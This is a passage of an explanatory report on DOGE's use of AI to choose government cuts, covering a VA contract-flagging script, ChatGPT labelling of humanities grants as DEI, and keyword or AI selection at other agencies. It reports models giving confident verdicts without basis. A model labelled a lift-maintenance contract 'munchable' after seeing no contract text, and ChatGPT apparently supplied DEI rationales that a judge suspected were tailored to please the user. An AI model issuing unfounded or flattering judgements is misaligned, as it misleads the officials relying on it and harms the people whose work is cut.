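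A contract could count as munchable because staff could easily do the work, even though the department planned to have far fewer staff. The department had a hiring freeze, and Trump officials had set a goal of cutting around 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 employees. Lavingia conceded to ProPublica that outside companies might do some of the listed jobs better, and said nobody wanted cuts that would force the department to hire "a bunch of people".

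The prompts mention DEI in three places, always as something to cancel, but never define it. Justin Fox's prompt for the humanities grants didn't define it either. At Veterans Affairs the missing definition had little effect, and the model flagged very few contracts for DEI. Procurement experts pointed out that the first few pages of a contract were unlikely to mention it.

Lavingia also asked the model to flag maintenance contracts as possibly overpriced if their cost seemed excessive, but he gave it no prices for comparison. Jaquith said that judging whether a price was reasonable was hard even for a person, and that he could not see how a language model would do it without a lot of specialised training.

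Few of the other published criteria concern waste. The prompt marks non-performing contracts and backup roles that duplicate work as munchable, but it does not explain how to recognise non-performance. The model mostly had to decide what kind of service a contract was for. The two thousand flags are therefore not a count of wasteful contracts, and Lavingia did not think he had found much waste. Michigan Public's *Former DOGE engineer says federal waste and fraud were 'relatively nonexistent'* (2025) quotes him as being "pretty surprised" at how efficient the government was.

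### One contract through both passes

The model flagged the department's contract for preventive maintenance of ceiling lifts at several medical centres, including three sites in Maryland. Staff use these motorised hoists to move patients who cannot move themselves.

In the first pass, the script sent the opening 10,000 characters and prompted the model for the ten details. The model returned "Not found" for every one, including the contract number and vendor name, which is strange because these normally appear in the first pages of a federal contract. The script may have failed to extract readable text from the file, as often happens with scanned documents, but ProPublica does not give a cause.

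Lavingia's script went on to the second pass, although a programmer can easily have a script stop at that point and set the file aside for a person to review. It sent the same characters with the criteria, and the model wrote that it had no evidence of "essential medical procedures or direct clinical support". With no information about the contract, the model labeled it munchable by "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services".

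The prompt made this outcome more likely. In the first pass the model could answer "Not found", but the second pass had no option for insufficient information. The only alternative to a verdict was "N/A", which Lavingia reserved for contract modifications. Under the level system, a contract was protected only if it showed a link to patient care, so a blank page counted against it.

The full contract did show that link, describing the lifts as "critical safety devices for employees and patients" that the contractor had to maintain and inspect. Lavingia's list of protected work included "maintenance of critical medical equipment", so by his criteria this was a false positive. If the model's input had included that one sentence from the contract, the model might well not have flagged it, although the conflicting entry on healthcare technology management could still have caused an error.

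The finished list would have placed the lift maintenance contract among those labeled "munchable", above all the contracts the model had not given that label. Only someone who read the justification or opened the contract would have noticed that the label had no basis.

### Revisions when the model flagged too little

Lavingia could correct the model only by changing the script or the prompt. One part of the prompt records such corrections, under a heading about clarifications "based on past analysis errors". It has three items:

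- Managing the lifecycle of drugs is munchable, unlike supplying them directly.
- Backup administrative roles are munchable, because they duplicate work.
- Extensions of contracts for renovation or modernisation are munchable, unless they are directly tied to patient care.

All three clarifications correct the model for failing to flag something. ProPublica found none that corrected it for flagging a contract it should have left alone.

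The list begins at number 2. Lavingia told ProPublica that he did not know why, but guessed that he had disagreed with the first item and left it out. He thought the section probably dated from a session in which someone from DOGE looked at an earlier version's results and complained that it was "not being aggressive enough".

This is the clearest evidence of how people at DOGE steered the model. If they corrected it only when it had wrongly left a contract unflagged, each revision would flag more contracts and leave in place the errors behind the internet and ceiling-lift cases. To find those errors, someone would have had to check the flagged contracts for ones the department needed. The engineer was in his first weeks and his colleagues wanted more cuts, so they were not well placed to do that and had little reason to try.

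The prompt lists 17 protected audits and inspections in such detail that someone may have added them in response to earlier flags they thought were wrong. The list could equally have come from the department's policy of keeping third-party certification. The prompt does not label the items as corrections, and the model kept flagging contracts of that kind.

### Lavingia's account

Lavingia's main defence is that he had too little time. Order 14222 gave agencies until 28 March to review their contracts, and he started 11 days before that deadline. "That's not possible — you have 90,000 contracts," he told ProPublica, adding that even with code it was "not really possible".

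The department gave the figure of 90,000 contracts in early March. By June its press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, put the total at 76,000, and the published statements do not explain the difference. ProPublica does not report how many contracts Lavingia ran through the script. The 2,000 flagged contracts would be between 2 and 3 percent of either total, but they could be a much larger share of those the model processed.

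He was right that one person could not read 90,000 contracts in 11 days, but the department had nearly half a million employees. A person can read 2,500 words in about ten minutes. At that speed, around 85 people could have read everything the model would have seen from all 90,000 contracts in the 22 working days between the order and the deadline. They would also have noticed blank pages. If the department had started only when Lavingia arrived, it would have needed nearly 190 people.

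The deadline also proved less strict than it looked in March. In June, more than two months after it passed, Kasperowicz said the department was still reviewing its contracts. The department would have had time to test the script on a few hundred contracts that staff had already judged, and to fix the errors it found.

"I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," Lavingia told ProPublica. He compared doing so to an episode of the comedy *The Office* in which a character drives into a lake while following his satnav. He said that others would vet the list and that no contract ended "without human review". The description on his GitHub page, as quoted in the Hacker News thread, also says "All code leads to human review."

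Lavingia also wanted others to use the script. He published it in late March, with Musk's approval, to invite improvements. He said it would have been "cool" if the whole federal government had used it and the public could have seen how the department was thinking about cuts. The two positions are compatible if he meant the script only as a first sort. But anyone who wants the whole government to use it should know how often it is wrong, and neither Lavingia nor the department has published a test of its accuracy.

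Contractors who found the public code wrote to him to ask how to protect their contracts or why they had lost them. A company usually cannot see the criteria behind a contract's cancellation. These contractors could read the criteria in the code, although it did not show whether an official had relied on the model's output.

Nextgov's *VA-based DOGE associate gets 'the boot' after publicly discussing his work* (2025) quotes Lavingia's diary, where he wrote that the "real decisions" came from the agency heads Trump appointed, and that they were wise to let DOGE be the "fall guy". He has an obvious interest in that view, but it fits the order of events at Veterans Affairs, where Collins was announcing hundreds of cancellations before anyone had written the script. DOGE dismissed Lavingia in May, after he spoke about his work to the magazine *Fast Company*. He had wanted to speed up veterans'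 disability claims, but wrote that he never got approval to release anything that would improve people's lives.

### The department's defence

Kasperowicz defended the department's review, telling ProPublica that as far as the department knew, nobody had done one like it before, and that it was happy to set a "commonsense precedent". He said the department would typically end contracts that were wasteful or duplicative, or that paid for services it could perform itself. He added that it would not cancel work that served veterans, or that it could not do itself, without a contingency plan.

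After members of Congress criticised the cancellations, he said that ending the contracts would not harm veterans' care, benefits or services and would free billions of dollars for them. In the same statement, which ProPublica quoted on 10 June, he said the decisions resulted from "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" by the career experts responsible for the contracts, senior leaders and contracting officials.

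The department had used nearly the same words on 3 March, before the script existed, when it said it had chosen 585 contracts through a "deliberative, multi-level review" by the same three groups. Both descriptions may be accurate, but wording that predates the script does not show how staff treated the model's list, or whether they knew that some of its verdicts were based on no information.

Kasperowicz argued that department staff made sound decisions, whatever the script produced. ProPublica had by then confirmed that at least two dozen of the flagged contracts had ended. This is compatible with his account, since reviewers may have agreed with the model on those contracts and rejected many others. In the statements ProPublica quotes, he did not defend the 10,000-character limit, the criteria or the $34 million valuations. Department officials declined to say whether they would keep using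 the script.

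## How was ChatGPT used to label humanities grants?

Over a few days in March 2025, Justin Fox of DOGE gave an OpenAI model short descriptions of 1,162 humanities grants and asked whether each related to DEI. He combined the answers with ratings that staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had already made, and marked 1,057 grants as DEI. DOGE then canceled nearly all of the agency's recent grants, including most of those that neither the staff nor the model had flagged.

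The known details of the labelling come from a lawsuit that scholarly associations and authors brought over the cancellations. *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' version, and Judge McMahon accepted much of it. In the *Video-Recorded Deposition of Justin Fox* (2026), Fox testified that the model mattered much less than the plaintiffs claim.

### The staff ratings

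NEH staff began sorting grants before anyone from DOGE arrived. The agency's chief information officer, Brett Bobley, emailed them asking them to review awards made since 2021. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, dates the email to 7 February (ACLS, 2026). Staff rated grants high, medium or low by how much they promoted DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology", a phrase from another of Trump's January orders, and marked the rest "N/A".

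The staff also judged grants by their subject. They rated a book about Black and Indigenous farmers in the Midwest "high" because it discussed racial discrimination and the taking of Indigenous land. They rated a study of Black women's experiences by Nicole Jenkins, who later joined the lawsuit, "medium". Michael McDonald, then NEH's acting chairman, said the ratings were meant to identify grants for possible termination. But staff could use the scale to record that a connection was weak.

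### Fox's keyword list

Fox had already made his own list. To prepare for his first meeting with NEH's leaders on 12 March, he downloaded grant descriptions from Grants.gov, a public federal website, and used a spreadsheet formula to find those containing any of about 55 terms. His "Detection Codes" included "immigrant", "refugees", "equality" and "citizenship", but not "white", "Caucasian" or "heterosexual". Fox testified that he "very well could have" included "heterosexual" and didn't know why he hadn't. He also said that "immigrant" could indicate DEI.

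He recalled 80 to 100 hits. His spreadsheet had the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", which he agreed reflected his and Nate Cavanaugh's subjective views. One of the "craziest" grants was for a virtual-reality project in which Native American guides would explain the landscape of Mesa Verde National Park. Another was for a project run by the Huntington Library and the University of Southern California on national identities and the struggle for democracy as seen from the American West.

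Fox said this keyword list "got thrown out" after the first meeting because NEH's own database had better and more recent descriptions. He never showed the list to the agency's leaders. On 20 May, DOGE posted examples of cancelled NEH grants on the social network X. Fox and Cavanaugh had helped draft the post, which included at least four grants from the list, all on LGBTQ subjects. Fox said he had read their full descriptions before judging them, but he had picked them out before he entered any grants into ChatGPT.

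### The ChatGPT pass

On Thursday 13 March, Adam Wolfson, NEH's assistant chair for programs, sent Fox and Cavanaugh the staff ratings. By the following Monday, Fox, who had been in government for about two weeks, had a merged spreadsheet that included ChatGPT's answers.

Fox used ChatGPT on grants that staff had marked N/A, and testified that he did so on his own initiative. Fortune (2026) attributes the prompts to both Fox and Cavanaugh, but Fox said he had made the spreadsheet alone and did not know whether Cavanaugh was aware of the model.

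Fox put each grant description after a fixed instruction in a spreadsheet cell, and the model's answer went in another column. He said he ran the model inside Excel. When a lawyer asked which model it was, he answered "OpenAI", then said it "wasn't ChatGPT" but a related language model. He accepted the name ChatGPT in later questions, and the court also uses that name.

The instruction began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", and asked for a yes or no with an explanation in under 120 characters. Fox also banned the phrases "this initiative" and "this description", presumably so the explanations would read better in a table.

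In another tab of the same workbook, Fox opened the instruction differently, telling the model to answer from the perspective of "someone looking to identify DEI grants" and asking whether the description involved DEI. The rest of the instruction was the same. The plaintiffs' figure of 1,162 refers to rows with the first wording.

Fox said the model was supposed to extract a key phrase, along with the four or five words around it, so that NEH's leaders could see why a grant might conflict with Trump's orders. But both prompts call for a verdict followed by a reason, and neither includes an instruction to copy words from the description.

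### What the model was not given

Fox did not define DEI for the model. When asked how the model interpreted the term, he replied, "I don't know." He thought a definition was unnecessary because he and Cavanaugh would adjust the results themselves.

The descriptions were usually no more than a paragraph. When NEH awards a grant, it normally also has an application, reviews by outside experts, a staff recommendation and advice from the National Council on the Humanities. Fox gave the model none of this material, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications. Cavanaugh testified that they looked at the description, the size of the grant and whether any money was left. They did not consult project websites, and Cavanaugh considered the description "thorough".

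A short summary may be enough to tell what a project is about, but it gives little indication of how good the research is. Fox said they weren't judging scholarly quality, only whether a grant conflicted with the orders or was wasteful.

### Why the prompt favoured "yes"

The words "at all" meant that even a slight connection to DEI counted. People use DEI to refer to race, sex, religion, disability, culture and access to institutions, and much of the humanities is about people and their cultures. Even a book attacking DEI would relate to it. An answer of "no" would have been justified much more often if Fox had defined DEI and asked whether a project's main purpose was to promote it.

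The 120-character limit, about 20 words, made this worse. The model could easily support a "yes" in that space by naming one connection, but a careful "no" might need to mention the connection and explain why it was too weak to count. The model also had no way to answer "unclear" or "only slightly".

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from DOGE's repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and had supplied them to satisfy him. Language models often give users the answers they seem to want. But spreadsheet tools usually send each row as a separate request, in which case ChatGPT would not have had access to the other rows. The second wording supports her suspicion better, because it stated that the user was looking for DEI grants.

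### Labels and the reasons the model gave

One of the strangest labels was for "How the City Became Plastic", a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to change their building and waste codes between 1950 and 1980. The model's output was "yes", followed by an explanation that the industry had "influenced municipal government officials to favor plastics", and then the hashtag "#DEI". The explanation summarises the project reasonably well, but only the hashtag connects it to DEI.

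That answer also broke Fox's formatting rules, because it is almost 180 characters long and uses the banned phrase "this description". A simple spreadsheet formula could have flagged answers like this for someone to read.

In other cases, the model classified wider access to historical material as DEI. One project would digitise anatomical flap books, which have layers of paper that readers lift to look inside the body. The output described this as "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". It gave a similar reason for labelling a project to digitise the papers of Thomas Gage, a British general who served in North America before the Revolution.

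ChatGPT labelled many projects as DEI because of the people they were about. Scholars wanted to use special imaging to recover damaged ancient texts that were attributed to Moses but left out of the Hebrew Bible. ChatGPT linked the work to DEI in one sentence about "Jewish thought". It also labelled a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs as DEI. McMahon does not quote the reason for that label, but she thought it was apparently the study's focus on a threatened ethnic and religious group. She found the label hard to reconcile with the fact that administrations of both parties, including Trump's first, had condemned China's conduct.

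ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax massacre, an attack on Black people in Louisiana after the Civil War, because the event "significantly impacted Black civil rights". Fox agreed with the label. He said the film focused on one race, and he would have treated a project about anti-white violence the same way. The plaintiffs reply that the record contains no case in which ChatGPT labelled a grant DEI because it concerned a white, male or heterosexual group.

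Fox also defended the label on *My Underground Mother*, a film about Jewish women forced into slave labour during the Holocaust. The rationale for the label was that the film contributed to DEI by "amplifying marginalized voices". Fox told the lawyer that the film was DEI because it focused on Jewish culture and on women within that culture.

Fox would probably have flagged both films without ChatGPT, because he counted a focus on a particular race, culture or gender as DEI. He would have been much less likely to find DEI in a history of the plastics industry.

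### The merged spreadsheet

Fox combined the staff ratings and the model's answers in a spreadsheet that gave each grant a "yes" or "no" for DEI. Every grant that staff had rated low, medium or high became a "yes", so a weak connection counted the same as a strong one. The "DEI Rationale" column recorded only that NEH had identified DEI involvement. *Grants Implicated by Equal Protection Claim* (2026) includes one such entry, for a grant to Professor Say Burgin. Another column was for decisions by McDonald and Wolfson, who did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT.

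The American Historical Association, another plaintiff, describes the ChatGPT list as a replacement for the staff's list, but McMahon found that Fox had combined the two. Cavanaugh had said the same in his testimony, though he called the DOGE part "our original list".

The plaintiffs say Fox copied the model's explanations word for word for the grants that staff had marked N/A. In the *Video-Recorded Deposition of Justin Fox*, Fox said that he and Cavanaugh had made "edits on every single one". But he answered "Portions of it, maybe" when a lawyer asked whether OpenAI's model had written the rationale for an Alaska Native language archive.

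The plaintiffs' account is better supported because they cite the spreadsheets, while Fox spoke from memory ten months later. Some of the text also looks unedited. In the rationale for a project on the Navajo and Lakota languages, "Diné" appears as "DinÃ©", a common error when text passes between programs. Someone editing the rationale would probably have corrected it.

Fox also testified that he had read every grant description himself. This is possible, since reading all 1,162 at a minute each would take a little over 19 hours. "I could've just filled it out on my own," he said, adding that he did not know why he had used ChatGPT instead.

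He did overrule some of the DEI labels. He remembered a few grants that favoured a particular race within a programme for American veterans. He and Cavanaugh removed them from the DEI group because they considered veterans' benefits "pro-America". They still thought the grants were related to race, so they were making an exception for a cause the administration supported rather than correcting a labelling mistake.

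Fox said the model was "only a tool" and "not the decision-making factor". His account of the veterans' grants partly supports this, since he did not always follow the model's labels. But the unedited explanations suggest that he often accepted what the model had written.

### How often the model said yes

The 1,057 grants marked DEI include grants that staff had already flagged, and Fox said he had not used the model on those. Dividing 1,057 by the 1,162 descriptions gives 91 percent, but this is therefore not the share to which the model answered "yes".

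*Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* says that staff had marked all 1,162 grants N/A, and Fox's testimony agrees. ACLS is less specific, describing them only as grants "in the NEH database".

According to the same document, neither staff nor ChatGPT had flagged about 400 of the grants that DOGE reviewed. If all of those were among the 1,162, ChatGPT answered "yes" for the other 760 or so, roughly two-thirds of the total. The remaining 300 or so of the 1,057 would then have come from staff ratings.

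| Group of grants | Approximate number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Marked N/A by staff and put to the model | 1,162 | Plaintiffs' count |
| Flagged by neither staff nor model | 400 | Plaintiffs' estimate |
| Flagged by the model | 760 | 1,162 minus 400 |
| Marked DEI in the merged spreadsheet | 1,057 | Plaintiffs' count |
| Flagged by staff | 300 | 1,057 minus 760 |

This estimate could be too high because the counts may cover slightly different sets of grants. Fox (2025) distinguishes active grants from expired ones in *NEH Grants*, an email of 19 March. If many of the 1,162 had expired and Fox left them out of the merged spreadsheet, fewer of the 1,057 came from the model and more from the staff.

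### The lists to cancel and to keep

If the DEI label alone had decided which grants ended, DOGE would have cancelled at most 1,057. Its lists "to cancel" contained about 1,477.

Fox and Cavanaugh also reviewed the roughly 400 grants that had no DEI flag. They presumed these grants were wasteful and marked them for termination unless they fit the administration's priorities. Wolfson testified that the two men had made clear they were not looking only for DEI.

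The aim appeared broader from the beginning. On 12 March, before he had the staff ratings, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 grants awarded under President Biden. It showed about $322 million in unspent money that DOGE could "presumably" claw back. McDonald understood the goal was to start with "a clean slate".

McDonald and Wolfson could propose saving a grant only if its project concerned the American Revolution or its cancellation would reflect badly on the administration. They could not propose anything related to DEI. DOGE rejected McDonald's broader request to spare grants that staff had marked N/A.

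The grants to keep included funding for editions of the papers of Albert Einstein, John Adams and the social reformer Jane Addams. One version of the list, *NEH Grants* (2026), has 29 awards, but according to the court, about 40 were spared in the end. A cancellation list with the same title, *NEH Grants* (2026), includes an excavation at Jebel Barkal in Sudan, once a major city of the ancient kingdom of Kush. The University of Michigan had been awarded $149,782 for the excavation but had not yet received any of it.

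DOGE also ended a $349,000 grant to replace the heating and air-conditioning system at the High Point Museum in North Carolina. Work had already started, according to Black Enterprise (2026). The museum recovered about 70 percent of the award through the grant's termination clause.

DOGE marked about 1,477 grants for cancellation, or roughly 97 percent, and spared 40. Assuming that all 1,057 grants with a DEI label were on the cancellation lists, about 420 of the listed grants had no label. The 40 spared grants would then all be unlabelled, as DOGE's rule required, so about 91 percent of the roughly 460 unlabelled grants were still cancelled.

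Most projects would have been canceled even if ChatGPT had answered "no", though for a different stated reason. A "yes" mattered more for the few grants that NEH's leaders might have saved, because DOGE's rule barred them from proposing to keep any grant related to DEI.

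## Where else was AI reported to guide cuts?

Outside Veterans Affairs and the humanities endowment, the evidence that AI guided the cuts is much weaker. Anonymous sources described its use at the Department of Education in February 2025. Five grant-making agencies later admitted in court that they had used keyword searches and, in some cases, AI tools. The Department of Energy chose which grants to end based on the politics of the recipients' states.

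### The Department of Education

The Washington Post was the first to report the Education Department case, in an article the Daily Herald also ran under the title *Elon Musk’s DOGE is feeding sensitive federal data into AI*. Two people with knowledge of DOGE's work said its staff had put data from across the department into AI software to examine programs and spending. One of them said the team was going through every dollar the department paid out, from contracts and grants to work trips. The data included internal financial records and personal details of people who managed grants.

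DOGE accessed the software through Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. That doesn't identify the model, because Azure customers can use models from many companies. The Post did not publish a prompt either, so the software may have classified contracts, as at Veterans Affairs, or done something simpler, such as grouping payments by supplier.

Sources told the Post that DOGE had already identified dozens of contracts as targets. One source said the team meant to eliminate every contract that was neither essential to operations nor required by law. A model could not determine from payment records alone whether a contract was essential or legally required. Someone would have had to supply the relevant statutes or check the model's list against them.

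DOGE and Microsoft declined to comment. Madi Biedermann, who handled communications for the department, said the DOGE staff were federal employees with the necessary clearances and that nothing "inappropriate or nefarious" was going on. In the remarks the Post quoted, she defended the staff's access to the data but neither confirmed nor denied that they used AI.

The same article describes another selection that needed no AI, only a list of course attendees. DOGE used training records to put roughly 100 employees on paid leave, and most of them had signed up for a single diversity course.

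One source said DOGE planned to repeat the process at many other agencies. Later in February, the Post reported only that employees elsewhere suspected it was happening. That passage appears in *DOGE’s grab of personal data stokes privacy and security fears* (2025), a notice from the Electronic Privacy Information Center.

### The National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds university research and science education. DOGE staff had been at the agency since 14 April 2025, according to six people cited in Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). The first round of cancellations totaled about $328 million, and officials chose the grants by subject.

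Messages released in October 2026 show where some of the later targets came from. Democracy Forward, a legal group that often sues the administration, obtained the messages, which involve Zachary Terrell, a DOGE associate at NSF. On 19 May 2025 he wrote, "WH just sent me a list of misinformation related grants that should be terminated." "WH" commonly stands for the White House. Terrell also used a list from the Florida governor's office and seems to have recommended ending grants in programs that Congress had required, according to FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026).

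These messages show officials passing lists to one another, but they don't show anyone using a language model or a keyword search. Whoever compiled the lists may have used either. NSF redacted the White House list, and even an unredacted list of grants might not show how someone chose them.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told Congress in July that the White House was not involved in deciding which NSF proposals got funding. When the messages came out, a White House spokesperson told FedScoop that Kratsios had been speaking for his own office, the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

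NSF said in a lawsuit brought by University of California researchers that it took its search terms from a 2024 report by Senator Ted Cruz, which accused the agency of politicising science, Higher Ed Dive reported. The hundreds of terms include "biases", "historically" and "clean energy". A search for them could flag a study of how to correct biases in a sample, or of a historically dry river basin.

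A model behind ChatGPT helped ProPublica find mistakes in Cruz's keyword-based database of roughly 3,500 grants. Reporters told the model to look for Marxist propaganda, "woke ideology" or DEI in the grants, and paid particular attention to those where it found none. They then read the researchers' full summaries of those grants and many others. Numerous projects merely acknowledged social inequality or had nothing to do with Cruz's themes.

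NSF also used an internal program called the "NSF Search Tool". The agency said the tool "developed dynamic, semantic terms" related to DEI and accessibility and generated a list of terms for flagging grants. The California researchers quote this description in their *Notice of Motion and Combined Motion for Summary Judgment and Class Certification* (2026).

A semantic search looks for related meanings as well as matching letters, so a search for "equity" might also return "underserved". Such tools often use a small language model to turn each word or passage into a list of numbers, with similar meanings close together. But counting which words tend to appear in the same documents can also suggest related terms. NSF says its tool suggested words to search for, which fits either method. Justin Fox gave ChatGPT a much larger role at the humanities endowment, where he asked it for a verdict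 on each grant.

The titles of the cancelled grants don't show whether a keyword search or a language model was used to select them. "Equity" appears in 238 of the titles and "gender" in 58. A keyword search would find all of these, but a language model looking for DEI would probably flag most of them too.

### What five agencies admitted in court

NSF gave this description in a set of stipulations, which are facts both sides in a lawsuit agree to treat as true. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Defense Department, the Transportation Department and the humanities endowment made similar stipulations. All five agencies agreed they had selected grants that expressed, or were presumed to express, viewpoints the administration disfavoured.

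According to the researchers' motion, the agencies used "search terms, keywords, or phrases" to find grants to review, and in some cases "artificial intelligence tools or software". The motion does not name the tools or the agencies that used them. The humanities endowment is an obvious candidate, given what Fox did there.

The agencies accepted these facts only "for purposes of this litigation", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants’ Cross Motion for Summary Judgment and Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion* (2026). The motion's summary of the stipulations refers to "search terms or other criteria" and does not mention AI.

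The two sides also agreed to skip discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which lawyers can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The California researchers had little need to learn which agencies had used AI, because their free-speech claim does not depend on whether a spreadsheet formula or a chatbot found the disfavoured grants.

NIH supplied the most detail. In some cases, it matched a particular term to a particular grant:

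| University of California campus | Subject of the grant | Approximate value | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Discrimination and health among older gay men | $800,000 | "structural racism" |
| San Francisco | Alzheimer's and dementia among Black women | $200,000 | "structural racism" |
| Irvine | Recruiting and retaining minority students in science | $256,000 | "workforce diversity" |

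NIH has reinstated all three grants following court orders. Higher Ed Dive found that dozens of other projects lost their NIH grants because they had diversity supplements, which are extra money to support researchers from underrepresented groups. Someone could identify those projects in a grants database without reading about the research.

NIH also acknowledged receiving some lists of grants from DOGE, and said it was "possible that DOGE used AI" to compile them. LAist reported this as a declaration by the agency, but it is weak evidence that DOGE used AI, because NIH was mainly saying that it didn't know. The officials who received the lists in 2025 may have known more than whoever drafted the statement in 2026. If those officials didn't know either, NIH was ending grants without knowing how DOGE had picked them.

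The Defense Department searched for terms such as "pay equity", "neurodiversity", "climate change", "decarbonization" and "air quality management". It also targeted grants that mentioned solar, wind or geothermal energy. The Transportation Department looked for work on "transportation equity" and "disadvantaged communities".

Keywords do not easily explain every Defense termination. Eli Berman, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, lost the remaining $248,991 of a grant for research on deterrence. None of the Defense terms that Higher Ed Dive lists obviously fits that subject. The department told him the award no longer served the goals of Minerva, the research program that had funded it. Officials may have judged his grant by the program it came from.

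### The Department of Energy and the states' votes

Staff in the Department of Energy's program offices reviewed more than 2,000 grants one by one, without considering the politics of the recipients' states. By September 2025 they had proposed ending 624. The White House budget office then picked 284 of these, and the department announced their termination on 1 and 2 October, at the start of a government shutdown.

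All but one of the 284 grants that were cut had a recipient or a place of work in a state that voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and has two senators who caucus with the Democrats. The exception went to a recipient in Canada. The other 340 grants, which were not cut, each had a link to a state that voted for Trump or has at least one Republican senator.

The department stipulated that it had based the choice "solely on the political identity of the grant recipient's state". The U.S. Department of Justice maintains that all 624 grants had already failed the department's review, so in its view politics decided only which of them to end. Filtering a spreadsheet by state would have been enough for that step.

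### Tools for contracts and for rules

The General Services Administration (GSA) planned a government-wide contract tool. In early February 2025 Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla employee who had just taken over GSA's technology group, told staff in a meeting that the group would be a "centralized place" to collect government contracts for AI to analyse. The Post obtained a recording, which is good evidence for the plan but does not show that anyone carried it out. Nothing public links Shedd's project to the lists of contracts that Homeland Security received from GSA and DOGE.

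GSA also had a chatbot, GSAi, for "general" tasks. Fortune (2025), citing WIRED, reported that DOGE made it available to about 1,500 workers after a pilot with around 150. The chatbot's release during the layoffs is not evidence that anyone used it to decide whether to cancel a contract, although employees could have.

DOGE extended the approach from spending to regulations. In spring 2025 it assigned Christopher Sweet, a student on leave from the University of Chicago, to rewrite the housing department's rules using AI, The Independent reported, again citing WIRED. By July, DOGE had a "Deregulation Decision Tool" that was supposed to analyse 200,000 federal regulations and select those no longer required by law. DOGE expected to eliminate half of them, according to Washington Post documents described in *Doge reportedly using AI tool to create ‘delete list’ of federal regulations*. Its slides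 also credited the tool with "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and with decisions on 1,083 sections of housing rules. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* reports that the housing decisions took under two weeks. These decisions did not themselves repeal any rules, although The Daily Beast wrote that DOGE was using AI to delete regulations. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes internal documents about SweetREX, apparently the same tool or a version of it. SweetREX would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule, lawyers would review the suggestions, and agency staff would make the final decision. However, the instructions treated elimination as "the default case", and staff who disagreed were asked to write down their reasons. It is unclear whether the housing department repealed any rule on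 the tool's advice, and its public inventory of AI uses does not list the tool.

### Which cuts can be put down to AI?

The evidence supports different conclusions at different agencies, and NIH appears twice because it used its own search terms as well as DOGE's lists.

| Status | Agency | Reported method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI documented | Housing and Urban Development | AI recommendations on which rules to repeal | DOGE's slides and instructions; no known repeal |
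| AI documented | One or more of the five agencies in the California case | AI tools to find grants for review | Stipulations, as quoted by the researchers |
| AI reported but unconfirmed | Education | AI analysis of spending data | Anonymous sources |
| AI reported but unconfirmed | NIH | AI used to compile DOGE's lists | NIH says it is possible |
| AI reported but unconfirmed | GSA | AI analysis of pooled contracts | Recording of a plan |
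| Keywords or political choice | NSF | Cruz's terms, a search tool and lists from other offices | Stipulation and released messages |
| Keywords or political choice | NIH, Defense and Transportation | Search terms | Stipulations |
| Keywords or political choice | Energy | Politics of the recipient's state | Stipulation |

The keyword cases are less certain than the Energy one because an agency that admits to using keywords may also have used a model. Higher Ed Dive reports that the humanities endowment admitted to using keywords such as "environmental justice", but does not mention ChatGPT. A reader of that account alone would take the endowment for another keyword case. Fox's prompts became known because a different group of plaintiffs sued and questioned him under oath.

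## How accurate were the selections?

Nobody knows what share of the AI-assisted selections were wrong, because neither DOGE nor the agencies are known to have tested the tools against expert judgments first. The indirect evidence is unfavourable. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities had seen no DEI risk in hundreds of grants that ChatGPT then linked to DEI, and Lavingia said that Veterans Affairs staff had to correct his script's errors. Auditors could trace far less in savings than DOGE had claimed, but they were auditing the cuts as a whole, most of which have no known link to AI.

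### Why there is no error rate

To measure the tool's errors, contracting staff could have judged a few hundred contracts without seeing the model's results, then counted the false positives (contracts the tool flagged that did not meet the criterion) and the misses (contracts that met it but were not flagged). Lavingia had a working version of his script on his second day, which left no time for this test. At the humanities endowment, Fox did not check how the model interpreted DEI, according to *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts*.

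Measuring accuracy would also have required an agreed definition of "wasteful", but the tests differed between agencies, and a tool that applied one perfectly would do badly on the others. The Department of Veterans Affairs considered how closely a contract supported veterans and whether staff could do the work themselves, according to its *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025). GAO found that Homeland Security counted a contract as "mission critical" if it directly concerned matters such as immigration enforcement, policing or public safety. At the humanities endowment, DOGE presumed that a grant was wasteful unless it suited the administration.

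Duplicate contracts are especially hard for a tool like Lavingia's to find. Veterans Affairs said it had discovered several contracts for exactly the same service, such as third-party certification of certain leases, and had ended some while keeping others. Two such contracts might be identical on paper, and one might be worth keeping only because the other is being ended. Lavingia's script sent the model one contract at a time, so the model had no way to detect that a second one existed.

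The definition of DEI makes an even bigger difference. In a hypothetical set of 100 humanities grants, 60 have some connection to a racial, religious or cultural group or to wider public access. Of those 60, 15 mainly argue for greater equity, and three of the 15 pay for a diversity programme. If a tool flags all 60, every flag is right under the criterion in Fox's prompt, which was whether a grant relates "at all" to DEI. A quarter of the flags are right if a grant must mainly argue for greater equity, and one in 20 is right if it must pay for a diversity programme.

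Fox's broad criterion also overlapped with the agency's legal purpose. As McMahon pointed out, Congress authorised the endowment to support work that would "reflect the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage", including the culture of minority and tribal communities. Even a flawless search for DEI-related grants would therefore have selected projects that Congress had specifically authorised the agency to fund.

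### Staff ratings against ChatGPT's labels

The humanities grants come closest to a test of accuracy, since staff and ChatGPT classified some of the same projects. ChatGPT appears to have answered "yes" for about 760 of the 1,162 grants that staff had marked N/A.

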